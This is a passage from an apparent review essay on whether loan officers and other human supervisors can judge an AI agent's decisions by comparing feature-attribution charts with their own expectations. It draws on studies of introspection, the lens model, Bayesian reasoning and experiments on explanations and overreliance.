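The first two rows are significantly better than chance, and the third has too few doctors to tell. But doctors who found their implied weights hadn't reported them significantly more accurately than doctors who failed to find theirs, so success may not show hidden self-knowledge. Harries suggests that doctors may have chosen charts that looked like good medical practice, which would make those with conventional reported weights more likely to find them. Doctors who succeeded in finding their reported weights did have weights more similar to the others in the set.

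Reading an agent's chart is closer to recognition than to recall. An officer who couldn't say in advance how many points an applicant should lose for a short stay at an address might still notice that nine is too many. But the doctors could compare a dozen charts, while a supervisor usually has only one. If Harries is right about what the doctors were doing, the officer may also be comparing the agent with an ideal of good lending that the officer doesn't follow in practice.

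### Better results with choices between homes and films

Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, argue that many older studies were unfair to their participants because they assumed everyone chooses by adding up weighted features. They ran five studies with 1,144 people in the US. In three of the studies, participants made 100 choices between two homes to rent or two films to watch, with nine features of each option shown in a table. Participants then reported how much they had cared about each feature and how they had combined the features.

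Morris and colleagues fitted several models to each person's choices. Only about 40% of people used the weighted-sum method. The others used one or more shortcuts: basing the choice on a single feature, giving equal weight to every feature they cared about, or noting which option was better on each feature but not by how much.

| | Homes, same choices for everyone | Homes, different choices for each person | Films |
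|---|---|---|---|
| Mean correlation between reported and fitted weights | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| The same, without people who used a single feature | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| Described their method correctly (chance is 17%) | 35% | 36% | 47% |

The second row matters because about half of the participants in the home studies relied on a single feature, which is easy to name. The others still did well. Their reported weights had roughly the right order and were also close in size to the fitted weights, with an average difference of 0.12 to 0.13 for homes and 0.21 for films on a scale from −1 to 1. These results are much better than the 147 decision scientists in a separate survey expected. They predicted an average correlation of 0.44 for homes. Only three predicted 0.80, and nobody went higher.

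People might have worked out their weights by looking back at their choices, as an outsider could. To test this, the other two studies showed each person all the choices made by one earlier participant and paid them for describing that participant's weights accurately. The observers' average correlations were about 0.63 for homes and 0.32 for films, so people knew something about themselves that their choices didn't reveal. They may have been directly aware of how they were deciding, or had private knowledge such as memories of past choices. A supervisor can use either kind of knowledge. The observers were in roughly the position of an officer who has watched an agent make 100 decisions and has no chart.

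Individuals' accuracy ranged from almost perfect to worse than chance. Neither their reasoning ability nor how introspective they rated themselves predicted how well they did. Without running this kind of test, a lender would therefore struggle to identify the officers who know their own weights.

The conditions favoured self-knowledge in some respects. Morris and colleagues told participants at the start to pay attention to how they made their choices. The researchers also acknowledge that people may be less aware of features not set out in a table, though this is less of a concern for loan officers, who often work from one. A bigger difference is that loan officers try to predict repayment, while these participants chose what they liked.

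### Reported weights as a guide to new choices

Cash and Oppenheimer (2024), in *Assessing Metacognitive Knowledge in Subjective Decisions*, worry that making 100 choices tires people and pushes them towards simple strategies they wouldn't normally use. Their Knowledge of Weights method needs only about a dozen. In their first study, people made 14 choices, each among three homes described by six features. A statistical model then estimated how much each person valued each level of a feature, using the whole group's answers to fill in what 14 choices couldn't show. The weight of a feature is its share of the total range in value:

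weightⱼ = 100 × (valueⱼ,best − valueⱼ,worst) / Σᵢ (valueᵢ,best − valueᵢ,worst)

If going from the worst commute to the best adds 30 units of value, and the worst-to-best gains for all six features add up to 100, the commute has a weight of 30%.

The average correlation between reported and implied weights was 0.54, and 0.53 when the same people repeated the task a day or two later. This correlation measures something different from the seemingly better results for homes in Morris and colleagues' studies. Morris and colleagues compared the nine features within each person, while Cash and Oppenheimer compared people on one feature at a time. Someone can know that the commute matters more to them than the size of the garden without knowing whether they care about commuting more than other people do. A supervisor mainly needs to know how much each feature matters to them relative to the other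 features.

In the repeat, people's reported weights were also more stable than the weights implied by their choices. The correlation between the two sessions was 0.76 for reported weights and 0.47 for implied weights. Cash and Oppenheimer calculated that the correlation for implied weights would have been about 0.75 if people had kept to their first-day preferences, so inconsistent choices caused much of the instability.

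| Weights from the first session | Predicted first-session choices | Predicted second-session choices |
|---|---|---|
| Implied by the choices | 93% | 84% |
| Reported by the person | 82% | 82% |

The implied weights predicted the choices they came from much better than people's reported weights did, but they predicted new choices only slightly better. Studies that treat implied weights as the truth, and any difference from them as a failure of self-knowledge, therefore underestimate how well people know their own weights.

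### Whether people think in weights at all

When these experiments ask people to describe their thinking as a list of weights, they often can, but a mental model may not normally take that form. *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior* (Jacovi, Bastings and colleagues, 2022) describes a mental model as a hypothesis about how an event came about. A good one is coherent, meaning that further observations of the agent don't contradict it.

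Drawing on psychological research, they argue that people explain behaviour by asking how the actor understood the situation, what caused that understanding, and what else affected the outcome. In one of their examples, a self-driving car misreads a 20 km/h sign as 50 because of dirt on its camera, so it is going too fast when it hits a bump, leaves the road and crashes. The car's reason for its speed was its belief that the limit was 50, the dirt and the sign caused that belief, and the bump contributed to the crash. People readily explain machines this way, and in a classic experiment they did the same even with simple moving shapes.

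An influence score shows that a word mattered but not how the model understood it. Jacovi and colleagues imagine a model that rates the review "Best Mexican I've ever had!" as positive, with an explanation that highlights "Mexican". The model might be treating the word as a nationality, in which case "Indian" could have the same effect, or as a type of food, in which case "fish" could. The highlighting is compatible with both, so readers have to guess, and those who guess wrong will mispredict what the model does with other reviews.

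The same thing could happen with the −9 for the rejected applicant's address. One officer might take a recent move as a sign of an unsettled life and find nine points reasonable, while another might suspect that the agent is penalising recent immigrants and object. But the first lender's agent has no hidden interpretation, because it only multiplies the number of years at the address by 1.5. The chart doesn't show why time at an address should predict repayment. Jacovi and colleagues' argument is stronger for agents that work with text or images, where the same word or region can play several roles.

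Some of Harries's doctors withheld cholesterol-lowering drugs from smokers to persuade them to quit. In a regression, smoking would have a negative weight, and an agent trained on these doctors' decisions might learn the same weight. A colleague who saw only the weight might think that the doctors, or the agent, believed smoking was harmless. Someone who knew the reason could predict that the doctors might treat a patient who had just quit.

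Jacovi and colleagues use thought experiments as examples and didn't test how often real readers guess wrong. They propose two remedies: filling in the missing parts of the story, and letting people check their guesses by changing the input, for instance by replacing "Mexican" with "Indian". The second suits a supervisor whose expectations are about reasons, because the supervisor doesn't have to turn those expectations into points.

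### Knowing one's own weights and knowing the right ones

When people choose a home for themselves, their own preferences are the standard. If they say the kitchen matters most and they choose accordingly, they have nothing more to get right. A loan officer's weights also have to match what predicts repayment, so an officer could describe those weights perfectly and still judge applicants badly.

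Psychologists separate these questions with the lens model, which compares a person's weights with the weights that best predict the outcome:

accuracy = G × Rₛ × Rₑ + C × √(1 − Rₛ²) × √(1 − Rₑ²)

Accuracy is the correlation between the officer's judgements and actual repayment. Rₑ is how well the best weights predict repayment, Rₛ is how closely the officer's judgements follow a weighted sum, and G is how well predictions from the officer's weights match those from the best weights. C covers any agreement between judgements and repayment that the weighted sums don't capture. If C is zero, an officer with G = 0.9 and Rₛ = 0.8 in a market where Rₑ = 0.6 has an accuracy of 0.43. The equation has no term for how well the officer knows their own weights.

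The equation also shows when poor accuracy isn't the judge's fault. Harries describes a study in which doctors in Illinois, Nebraska and Virginia differed in how accurately they estimated whether patients had pneumonia. The symptoms were less informative in Illinois.

People can learn good weights if they get clear feedback. In *Subjective versus Statistical Importance Weights*, John and Edwards (1978) taught students to price diamonds from their cut, colour, clarity and carat weight. In the first of two experiments, nine students estimated the prices of 100 diamonds and saw the correct price after each one. These prices came from a formula that added 400 dollars per point for carats, 200 for cut, 100 for clarity and 50 for colour, plus a fixed amount and some random error. Across both experiments, prices calculated from the students' reported weights corresponded closely to prices calculated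 from the true ones.

The students could state the weights better than they could apply them. Over the last 50 diamonds of the first experiment, the median correlation between their estimates and the correct price was 0.76. Counting all four features equally would have given 0.73, and looking only at carats 0.84. John and Edwards took their results as strong evidence that people are aware of their own thinking. But three of the nine students reported weights that didn't fit the estimates they had just been making, so the experiment is better evidence that people can know the right weights than that they know their own.

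So an officer's expectations can be useful for checking an agent even if they misdescribe how the officer decides. Where those expectations came from matters more. Harries's doctors agreed with each other more in the weights they reported than in the weights they used, which suggests that their reports drew on shared ideas about good practice. Such ideas may rest on solid research, as many of those about heart disease do, or on habit. Experience may not correct them, because a lender rarely finds out whether the people it turned down would have repaid. An officer could spend years rejecting people who have just moved without learning whether they are a worse risk.

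## Comparing the scores with what the supervisor expected

Even if the chart is faithful, and the officer reads it correctly and has sensible ideas about lending, the officer still has to draw a conclusion from the comparison. The obvious conclusion is to rely on the agent when the scores look as expected and doubt it when they look strange. This makes sense only if scores look strange more often when the agent is wrong than when it is right.

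### Four applicants

The first lender's formula can produce every combination of expected or strange scores with right or wrong outputs. The officer expects missed payments and income to matter, and the address to hardly matter. The pass mark is still 55 points, and the baseline is still the average applicant, who has 68 points.

| Applicant | Income (thousands), missed payments, years at address | Attributions in the same order | Output | What the applicant would do with a loan |
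|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 44, 5, 8 | +2, −20, 0 | Fail (50 points) | Default |
| Ben | 60, 0, 8 | +10, +5, 0 | Pass (83 points) | Default |
| Carla | 36, 1, 0 | −2, 0, −12 | Fail (54 points) | Default |
| David | 36, 1, 0 | −2, 0, −12 | Fail (54 points) | Repay |

Anna's scores look as expected, and the agent is right to reject her. Ben's scores are just as reassuring, but the agent gets his case wrong because his job ends next month, and the form has no question about that. The officer would have reasoned the same way and made the same mistake.

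Carla and David have both just moved, and the officer thinks it absurd that this lowered their scores by 12 points. Carla has also just started a new job, which she will soon lose. The agent is right about her for a reason unfamiliar to the officer, which is that people who have recently moved have often recently changed jobs too. The agent is wrong about David, who moved to be closer to a job he has held for ten years. Their charts are identical because the agent received the same inputs for both. The officer could tell them apart by asking about their jobs, but not by studying the charts.

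Boggust, Hoover and colleagues (2021), in *Shared Interest*, found the same combinations in models trained on images and text. They compared the set of features that an attribution method picked out, S, with the set that people had marked as important, G:

overlap = |G ∩ S| / |G ∪ S|

If the officer marks income and missed payments, and Carla's two longest bars are for address and income, the overlap is one of the three features named. One image classifier relied on almost exactly the region people had marked, but answered "motor scooter" where the label was "moped". Another correctly recognised a snowmobile, but did so from a helmet, so it might give the same answer for a picture of a helmet without a snowmobile.

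They also showed a dermatologist the results of a skin cancer classifier, sorted by overlap and correctness. In some correct cases, the classifier had relied on both the lesion and the skin around it. The dermatologist found this interesting, since cancerous cells can extend beyond the visible edge, and wondered whether the model could see changes that doctors miss. In other cases, it had relied on unrelated skin or on objects in the photograph. The dermatologist tolerated a few of these, but after seeing how many there were said, "I would discard the model." It therefore took medical knowledge to tell whether a departure from the expected region made the model look more capable or useless.

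### When a match is informative

Bayes' rule gives the chance that an output is right once the officer has seen that its scores match expectations:

P(right | match) = P(match | right) × P(right) / [P(match | right) × P(right) + P(match | wrong) × P(wrong)]

Suppose the agent is right about 800 of 1,000 applicants, and its scores match the officer's expectations in 90% of those cases. The value of the comparison depends on how often the scores also match when the agent is wrong.

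| | Scores match in 80% of wrong outputs | Scores match in 30% of wrong outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Matches: right, wrong | 720, 160 | 720, 60 |
| Chance of being right after a match | 82% | 92% |
| Mismatches: right, wrong | 80, 40 | 80, 140 |
| Chance of being right after a mismatch | 67% | 36% |

In the first column, a match barely changes the 80% the officer started with. A mismatch lowers it, but the agent is still twice as likely to be right as wrong. An officer who overturned every output with mismatched scores would correct 40 errors and create 80, so accuracy would fall from 80% to 76%. In the second column, the same policy would raise accuracy to 86%.

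Overturning mismatches also becomes a worse policy as agents improve. If an agent is right 95% of the time and the more favourable match rates in the second column apply, an output with strange scores has a 73% chance of being right. Strange scores would be a good reason to look into a case, but not to reverse the agent's output.

The two columns differ only in how the agent's wrong outputs look. So an officer who has noticed that good decisions usually come with sensible charts doesn't yet know whether a sensible chart is evidence of a good decision. To find out, the officer needs a record of wrong outputs, which lenders rarely have for the people they turned down.

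The comparison also reveals some kinds of error better than others. Cases like Ben's will look normal on any chart, because the agent had no information about what went wrong. An agent that penalises missed payments too heavily can also look normal, while one that relies on a spurious cue is more likely to look strange. The comparison is therefore most useful for agents whose errors come mainly from using the wrong features. Making scores more plausible but not more faithful would make it less useful, because wrong outputs would look sensible too.

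*AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) applied a similar test to written explanations of an AI's answers to questions. It measured 57 properties of each explanation, such as length, readability and whether it quoted the question. It found a gap between the properties that predicted a correct answer and those that predicted which explanation people would choose.

### What a chart can add for someone who doesn't know the task

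Carla and David illustrate a more general problem. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, distinguish three things that an explanation might help a person understand:

- the task's true rule, such as which applicants would repay
- the model's rule, such as the lender's points formula
- the model's errors, which are the cases where the two rules disagree

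They proved that, without assumptions about people's intuitions about the task, an explanation can improve their understanding of the model's rule but not of the true rule or the model's errors. The positive half is easy to see, since someone who can't see the output may be able to work it out from the explanation. The argument for the negative half assumes that the person can see the output:

1. Software computes the explanation from the model and the case.
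2. Once the model and the case are fixed, the explanation therefore carries no further information about the true answer.
3. The output on display is already the model's best guess at the true answer.
4. Someone with no other knowledge can therefore do no better than accept the output, whatever the explanation looks like.

Their example is an alien who doesn't understand human language and has to sort texts by topic. If "basketball" gets a high score, the alien can learn that the model associates this string of symbols with sport, but not whether that association is correct. So when people don't already know the answers, a person working with an AI can do better than either would alone only if the person knows something about the task.

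That knowledge can concern relevance (whether a feature should count at all) or mechanism (whether it pushes the output in the right direction). It can also be wrong. In one of their examples, a model that detects fake hotel reviews gives a high score to the word "Chicago". They first use it to show how intuition can catch a mistake, since the name of a city seems irrelevant to whether a review is honest. Later they use it to show how an explanation can teach people something. The fake reviews in the data were all about hotels in Chicago, and people who invent a stay tend to leave out details such as the neighbourhood. A reader who sees only the high score can't tell whether it reveals a mistake in the model or something the reader didn't know.

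People seem to make this distinction poorly without help. *Why is "Problems" Predictive of Positive Sentiment?* (2024) tested words that were useful for classifying reviews but looked wrong to readers. Participants who saw no supporting material did no better than guessing. They were right 50% of the time about whether a word pointed to a positive or a negative review, and 25% of the time about whether the model should treat it as strong evidence.

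The proof also assumes that the explanation comes from the model alone, but designers can add other information. Chen, Feng and colleagues suggest reporting how accurate the model is when a certain feature is important. For example, even the alien could use a report that the model is right 90% of the time when "Chicago" scores highly.

Another assumption is that the displayed output includes everything in the model that would help. A lender that displays only "pass" hides whether the applicant got 56 points or 96. Even without any knowledge of lending, an officer can recover the total by adding up the attributions, and narrow passes are usually more likely to be mistakes. The officer still couldn't decide the case better than the agent, but would know which cases to refer to a colleague. The proof doesn't cover this possibility because it treats the whole model as known, while the officer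 may see only its verdict.

The proof also assumes a reader who uses all the available information rationally. Real people often ignore good advice, so a chart could improve their decisions merely by persuading them to follow an accurate agent. Lai, Carton and Tan (2020), in *Harnessing Explanations to Bridge AI and Humans*, suspected that this had happened in earlier experiments. In every experiment they knew of where explanations had improved people's accuracy, greater trust in a more accurate model could account for the improvement.

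Finally, the theorem applies to one case at a time. An officer who saw hundreds of charts and learned how each loan turned out could discover which scores tend to go with errors. But that knowledge of the task would come from the outcomes, which fits the theorem's main point.

### How much strange scores change people's minds

Chen, Feng and colleagues also ran an experiment with 242 people, who judged from age and education whether someone earned more than $50,000. The researchers made up the predictions and the explanations, and each explanation highlighted one of the two features. For 106 participants they replaced the feature names with "A" and "B", which kept these participants from using most of what they already knew. They agreed with 71% of the predictions, compared with 54% for those who saw the real names.

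Seventy of the participants who saw real names held the expected views, that education matters more than age and that both raise income. When the AI predicted a high income for a young person with a master's degree, or a low one for an older person who had left education after middle school, they agreed 91% of the time if the explanation highlighted education and 84% of the time if it highlighted age. Highlighting age made no sense by their own standards, since it implied that being 24 was the reason for a high income, but it lowered agreement by only seven percentage points. When the prediction itself went against their expectations, agreement fell to 25% or less. People were evidently judging the prediction much more than the scores. Because the profiles were invented and had no true answers, the experiment can't show whether disagreeing was ever the better choice.

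Strange scores had a clearer benefit in an experiment by Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022), in *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*. They proposed that people read a heatmap by comparing it with the one they would draw themselves:

P(label | heatmap) ∝ P(label) × exp[−λ(1 − similarity)]

P(label) is the probability a person assigns, before seeing the heatmap, to the AI giving that label. Similarity is how closely the heatmap resembles the regions people would mark for the label, and λ sets how strongly a difference counts against the label. Participants saw 89 photographs, 59 of which the AI had misclassified, and guessed which of two labels the AI had given, one of which was always correct. Without heatmaps, they expected the AI to be right 73% of the time.

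Heatmaps raised the share of correct guesses by about 14 percentage points when the AI was wrong and lowered it slightly when the AI was right. The theory's predictions correlated at 0.86 with people's answers across images, though some of this must be because the theory starts from people's guesses without a heatmap. So the heatmaps of mistakes tended to look different from what people expected. But participants could see what was in each photograph, so anyone shown the AI's label would have spotted the mistake without a heatmap. That isn't possible in a task like lending, where a loan officer can't see whether an applicant will repay.

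### Disputing the scores and deferring to them

In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023), Chen, Liao and colleagues recorded what people think while they make such comparisons. Their 26 participants were mostly software engineers, data scientists and researchers. Half used a profile with nine features, such as age, occupation and hours worked, to judge whether someone earned more than $50,000. The other half read online biographies and chose each person's profession from five options.

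Each participant practised on five cases with feedback, then judged 16 cases alone. They judged the same 16 again with an AI's prediction and an explanation, while thinking aloud. For eight cases, the explanation was a set of LIME scores, shown as a bar chart or as coloured words. For the other eight, it was the two most similar people in the training data, with the AI's prediction and the true answer for each. The researchers chose the cases so that the AI was wrong on six of the 16, which is more often than normal. Their counts, added across the two tasks, are as follows.

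| Explanation | Cases | Participants right alone | Participants right with the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature scores | AI right (130) | 95 | 114 |
| Feature scores | AI wrong (78) | 31 | 16 |
| Similar examples | AI right (130) | 88 | 114 |
| Similar examples | AI wrong (78) | 38 | 34 |

When the AI was right, participants made better decisions with either kind of explanation than they had alone. When it was wrong, participants with feature scores did about half as well as they had alone, while those with examples did nearly as well as before. Overall accuracy was about 71% with examples and 63% with feature scores, compared with 62.5% for the AI alone.

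Participants overrode the AI mainly because they had a strong view of the answer, disagreed with how the AI had used the features, or saw signs that its prediction was unreliable. One participant was so sure that truck drivers earn well that they ignored a prediction of low income. Others disputed the weight the AI gave a feature, for example because they thought age should count for more than education.

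Disputing the weights helped some participants and misled others. In the only three cases where feature scores helped someone correct an error that they and the AI had both made, the participant had disagreed with the weights. But other participants had the same right answer as the AI and abandoned it because a detail of the scores bothered them, such as the exact weight of a feature. Any officer who treats a bar of the wrong length as evidence against the whole output runs the same risk.

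Participants also changed their own views to fit the scores. One doubted that a biography belonged to a professor, then saw that the AI had highlighted medical words. The participant realised that the person might be a professor of medicine and accepted the prediction. This is sensible if the AI is right, but people can also talk themselves into accepting a wrong prediction in the same way.

The records also show why people abandoned correct answers when the AI was wrong. With feature scores, this happened eight times in the income task. In five of those cases, participants said they had no strong view and deferred to the AI. In the other three, they agreed with the scores but had considered only some of them. It happened ten times with the biographies, and in four of those cases participants accepted the prediction even though they disagreed with the highlighting.

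Examples helped partly because participants could read the case first and form a view. Coloured words drew their attention to what the AI had used, and one participant described scanning the colours instead of reading. Similar cases also suggested features that people hadn't considered, without requiring them to judge whether a weight was the right size. Most importantly, the examples showed whether the AI had been wrong before. The AI was wrong on both examples in 23 of the 78 cases where its prediction was wrong, and in none of the 130 where it was right. Chen, Feng and colleagues' theorem excludes this kind of information about the model's errors, because it comes from true answers as well as from the model.

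The feature scores also gave a sign that the AI might be wrong. Chen, Liao and colleagues marked cases in which the positive and negative scores nearly balanced. They counted 41 among the 78 cases where the AI was wrong and 23 among the 130 where it was right, so near-balance was about three times as common among errors. Only a few participants noticed. The useful comparison in this study may have been between the scores for and against the prediction, rather than between the scores and one's own ideas.

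The study has no condition in which people saw the AI's prediction without an explanation, so the feature scores may not have caused the overreliance. Seeing a wrong prediction could have been enough to cause it, and the examples could have counteracted it. The sample was also small, and people who have to think aloud probably pay more attention than they would at work.

Examples don't always help in this way. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that people shown examples were more likely than those shown feature scores to switch from a wrong answer to the AI's right one. But they were less likely than people given no explanation to keep a right answer when the AI was wrong. Chen, Liao and colleagues discuss another study, by Wang and Yin, in which examples did worse than feature scores. That study used only examples the model had got right,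 so people couldn't learn about its mistakes from them.

### Prior beliefs and first impressions

A match is more persuasive to people who already agree with the output. In a study by Chen, Liao and colleagues, some participants decided quickly when the AI confirmed a strong view, sometimes without looking at the explanation. If someone does look, scores that fit the same view will seem like independent support, even though the person and the AI may be making the same mistake. In a test of written explanations, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* found that people who said they relied more on the AI also used its explanations slightly more (a correlation of 0.26) and the underlying evidence slightly less (−0.29). These correlations don't show which came first, but they fit the idea that people who have decided to rely on the AI use its explanations to confirm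 that decision.

Checking a chart is also easier than noticing what the agent has missed. Lai and colleagues describe an experiment on detecting abusive comments in which explanations led people to wrongly mark fewer harmless comments as abusive, but also to let more abusive ones through. They suggest that people find it easier to reject a wrongly highlighted phrase than to spot an abusive one the model has missed. An officer might similarly object to the points taken off for an address but not ask why the agent doesn't consider time in a job.

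Comparison seems to work better when people have a firm rule about what an agent must not use. *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (2025) tested five ways of displaying explanations of biased models, including SHAP and LIME. The better people understood a display, the more bias they saw and the less they trusted the model. But redesigning a display to make the bias less apparent restored some trust, even when people still understood the display well. *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (2026) warns that even accurate explanations can give such models undeserved authority. A clear rule against using gender or race therefore protects people only if the display makes violations easy to see.

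The order in which people see an agent's successes and failures also matters. Nourani, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of User Backgrounds and Impressions*, asked 110 students to check whether kitchen staff were following a set of rules, using an AI that searched cooking videos for actions and objects. Everyone checked the same rules, but one group began with rules involving things the AI recognised well, and the other with rules involving things it recognised badly. About half of each group also saw explanations, which marked the parts of a video behind each answer and showed the AI's confidence in what it had detected.

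Students who saw the AI's strengths first made more mistakes, apparently because they relied on it too much. Those who saw its weaknesses first made fewer, but underestimated how well it recognised the things it was good at. Since both groups had the same evidence by the end, a difference in their final opinions of the AI is a sign of bias rather than just a reasonable response to different experience.

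Explanations didn't remove the effect. Students who saw them made about as many mistakes as those who didn't and predicted the AI's answers no better (60% correct in both groups, where guessing would give 50%), but they were more confident in their predictions. These explanations were not strictly influence scores, so a bar chart might work differently. Nourani and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, a guided introduction that shows mainly strengths but includes some errors and explains why each one happened. A lender following this suggestion would choose an officer's first cases deliberately, because the cases that happen to arrive in the first week could affect how the officer judges the agent long afterwards.

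## Judging whether a single decision is right

A loan officer reviewing a single application has to accept or overturn the agent's output. If influence scores help, officers who see them should accept more correct outputs, or reject more incorrect ones, than officers who see only the outputs. Researchers have made this kind of comparison with brain scans, card payments, hotel reviews and many other types of data, and the explanations have usually made little difference.

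### Measuring whether the scores help

The table shows invented results for an officer who judges 100 applications, 80 of which the agent gets right.

| | Working alone | With the output | With the output and the scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right outputs accepted, of 80 | – | 72 | 76 |
| Wrong outputs rejected, of 20 | – | 6 | 2 |
| Right decisions, of 100 | 65 | 78 | 78 |

The officer does just as well with the output alone as with the output and the scores, so the scores contributed nothing. Comparing the last column with the first would wrongly credit them with 13 extra right decisions. The fair control is a person who sees the output without the scores, because a comparison with someone working alone mainly tests how good the agent is.

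Team accuracy, the share of decisions that the person and the agent together get right, can also stay the same when the person's behaviour changes. In the last column, the officer accepts more right outputs and more wrong ones, and the two effects cancel out. Overreliance has risen, from 14 accepted wrong outputs to 18, which might matter to a lender that loses more from a bad loan than it gains from a good one.

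Someone who accepts a wrong output might have made the same mistake without it. To separate the two, some experiments ask for a decision before and after people see the AI's advice. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* uses two measures of this kind, which Schemmer and colleagues had proposed:

relative AI reliance = (wrong first answers changed to the AI's right answer) / (cases where the first answer was wrong and the AI was right)

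relative self-reliance = (right first answers kept against a wrong AI) / (cases where the first answer was right and the AI was wrong)

An officer who always follows the agent gets 1 on the first measure and 0 on the second. Feature scores that helped people tell good advice from bad would raise at least one measure without lowering the other. Schemmer and colleagues found that feature scores raised the first measure but did not significantly change the second. The later experiment, with 274 participants, found no benefit on either measure from feature scores, examples or a combination, compared with AI advice without an explanation.

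Many studies also ask people how confident they are. Higher confidence is an improvement only if it goes with being right more often.

How useful explanations appear depends heavily on the control group. *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020) compared people who had no AI with people who saw an AI's predictions, either alone or with explanations. The predictions tended to help, but the explanations added no specific benefit.

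A study of 35 neurosurgeons gave a similar result. Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review of 51 studies with clinicians. The surgeons read 25 brain MRI scans under three conditions in sequence. They were right 82.5% of the time on their own, 87.7% with an AI's prediction, and 88.5% with the prediction and a heatmap. The prediction accounts for 5.2 points of the six-point gain. The remaining 0.8 was not statistically significant, and practice could account for some of it because the heatmap condition came last.

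Yet the review cites the whole rise from 82.5% to 88.5% as an example of a positive effect on decisions. It reports such an effect in 23 of the 34 studies that measured effects on decisions. If others among the 23 also compared explained AI with no AI, that count makes explanations look more helpful than they are.

### Eight versions of the same chart

Oliveira e Silva and colleagues used the right control, in a setting close to the loan officer's. Their 37 participants, five of them professional fraud analysts, completed 3,735 case reviews. The cases came from five datasets covering card fraud, two kinds of credit risk, income, and health risks in pregnancy. For each dataset, the researchers trained a logistic regression model and a model that combines many decision trees.

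The screen showed the model's risk score, the raw data and a bar chart of the four largest attributions, with reason codes such as "Age value of 70 is high". Participants chose "risk" or "no risk", rated their confidence as weak, moderate or strong, and marked the explanation as clear or confusing. The chart's format was always the same, but its numbers came from one of eight variants of the Shapley value, which differ in what replaces a missing feature. Some cases had no explanation.

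The results are odds ratios. For accuracy and confidence, the baseline is the cases without an explanation, so 1 means no difference and 1.5 means the odds were 50% higher. For clarity ratings, the baseline is the average across participants' ratings.

| What replaces a missing feature | Right decision | Confidence | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 1.04 | 1.20 | 0.57 |
| The average | 1.05 | 1.49 | 1.17 |
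| Any value in the possible range | 0.84 | 1.02 | 0.79 |
| Values from the data at large (marginal) | 0.76 | 1.11 | 1.18 |
| The same, but each feature drawn separately | 1.19 | 1.20 | 1.52 |
| Values from similar cases (conditional) | 0.99 | 1.58 | 1.23 |
| Values from an altered case with a different output | 1.02 | 1.55 | 1.25 |
| Values from cases with outputs in a chosen range | 0.79 | 1.30 | 0.68 |

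No variant reliably changed accuracy or saved time on the slowest cases. Three raised the odds of higher confidence by about half, and charts with a zero baseline made a typical review about 16% longer.

The accuracy figures are imprecise, however. If participants were right about 75% of cases without an explanation, the most favourable variant, with an odds ratio of 1.19, could have left them anywhere from 71% to 84% accurate, given the study's margin of error. A lender can conclude that nobody has shown a benefit from choosing among these variants, but the study doesn't rule out a moderate benefit or harm.

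Oliveira e Silva and colleagues interpret the extra confidence as a serious risk of automation bias, the habit of deferring to a machine. The extra confidence is concerning because an officer who feels surer is presumably less likely to investigate a case further. But greater confidence with unchanged accuracy doesn't show that people accepted more wrong outputs. Participants were also still less confident when the model was uncertain and when its score was further from the truth.

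Errors in the model's score affected participants' accuracy much more clearly than any explanation did. The odds of a right decision fell steeply as the error grew (odds ratio 0.19). Either participants mostly followed the model, or the same cases were hard for both.

The five professional analysts did about as well as everyone else, but five is too few to conclude much about experts. Many of the other participants knew machine learning and Shapley values well, so inexperience with such charts doesn't explain the results.

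The study also tested whether standard quality measures calculated for each explanation, such as the deletion score and stability under small changes to the input, predict how people respond to a chart. None of them was associated with greater clarity or confidence. Charts that concentrated the scores on a few features were associated with lower confidence, although designers usually assume that shorter explanations are easier to follow. The variant in the last row of the table produced the most concentrated charts, and participants tended to find them confusing.

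These measures can still be useful. A deletion score is meant to test whether a chart describes the model. But a faithful chart can be confusing, so a lender can't use a good deletion score as evidence that its officers will understand the chart.

### Charts with random scores

In *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020) gave some of their 796 participants a chart of random numbers. The chart served as a placebo, like the pill given to some patients in drug trials because people may improve merely from receiving one.

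Participants judged models instead of single decisions. They saw explanations of two models that predicted the price of Airbnb listings and chose the one they thought would be more accurate in the real world. One model was trained on listings in New York and the other on listings in Los Angeles. The test listings were all from New York, so the New York model was the right choice. Each participant made ten choices. The explanations were charts of SHAP scores, the weights of a linear regression (ridge or lasso), or random scores.

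| Scores on the chart | Right choices, 19 numeric features | Right choices, eight further features added |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 49.5% | 60.2% |
| Ridge weights | 55.1% | 46.7% |
| Lasso weights | 54.1% | 54.3% |
| SHAP | 52.6% | 69.5% |

SHAP's 69.5% is almost 20 points better than guessing, but only about nine points better than the result with the placebo, a random chart. Participants given the random chart also beat chance in that column, perhaps because the screen showed each model's error on the listing. Always choosing the model with the smaller error would have been right six times out of ten with the extra features and five times out of ten without them, which is close to the observed results. Dinu and colleagues consider this explanation plausible but say it needs its own test.

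SHAP's advantage over the random chart almost disappeared with the simpler data, and ridge weights went from best to worst when the researchers added features. A lender therefore can't assume a display that worked for one set of features will work for another.

Random scores have also helped people judge single cases. In a 2019 experiment by Lai and Tan, people decided whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) reanalysed the results in *Explanations are a Means to an End*. They found that heatmaps of the words that mattered to the AI raised accuracy by ten percentage points over the same information without an explanation, compared with eight points for similar examples and seven for heatmaps of randomly chosen words.

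The margins of error for the real and the random heatmaps overlap, so the content of the scores may have contributed only a small part of the benefit, or none. The random highlighting may have helped for reasons that have little to do with comparing scores and expectations. It may have made participants read more carefully, or it may have made the AI look more credible, and following a fairly accurate AI is a good policy for people who are bad at the task.

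### When the output is wrong

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran experiments in which people estimated apartment prices with the help of a model. People could predict the model's outputs better when it used fewer features, but seeing its internals could make them worse at noticing its bad predictions. This is a problem for using forward simulation as a test of good supervision, because an officer can know how an agent will score an applicant without noticing that the score is absurd.

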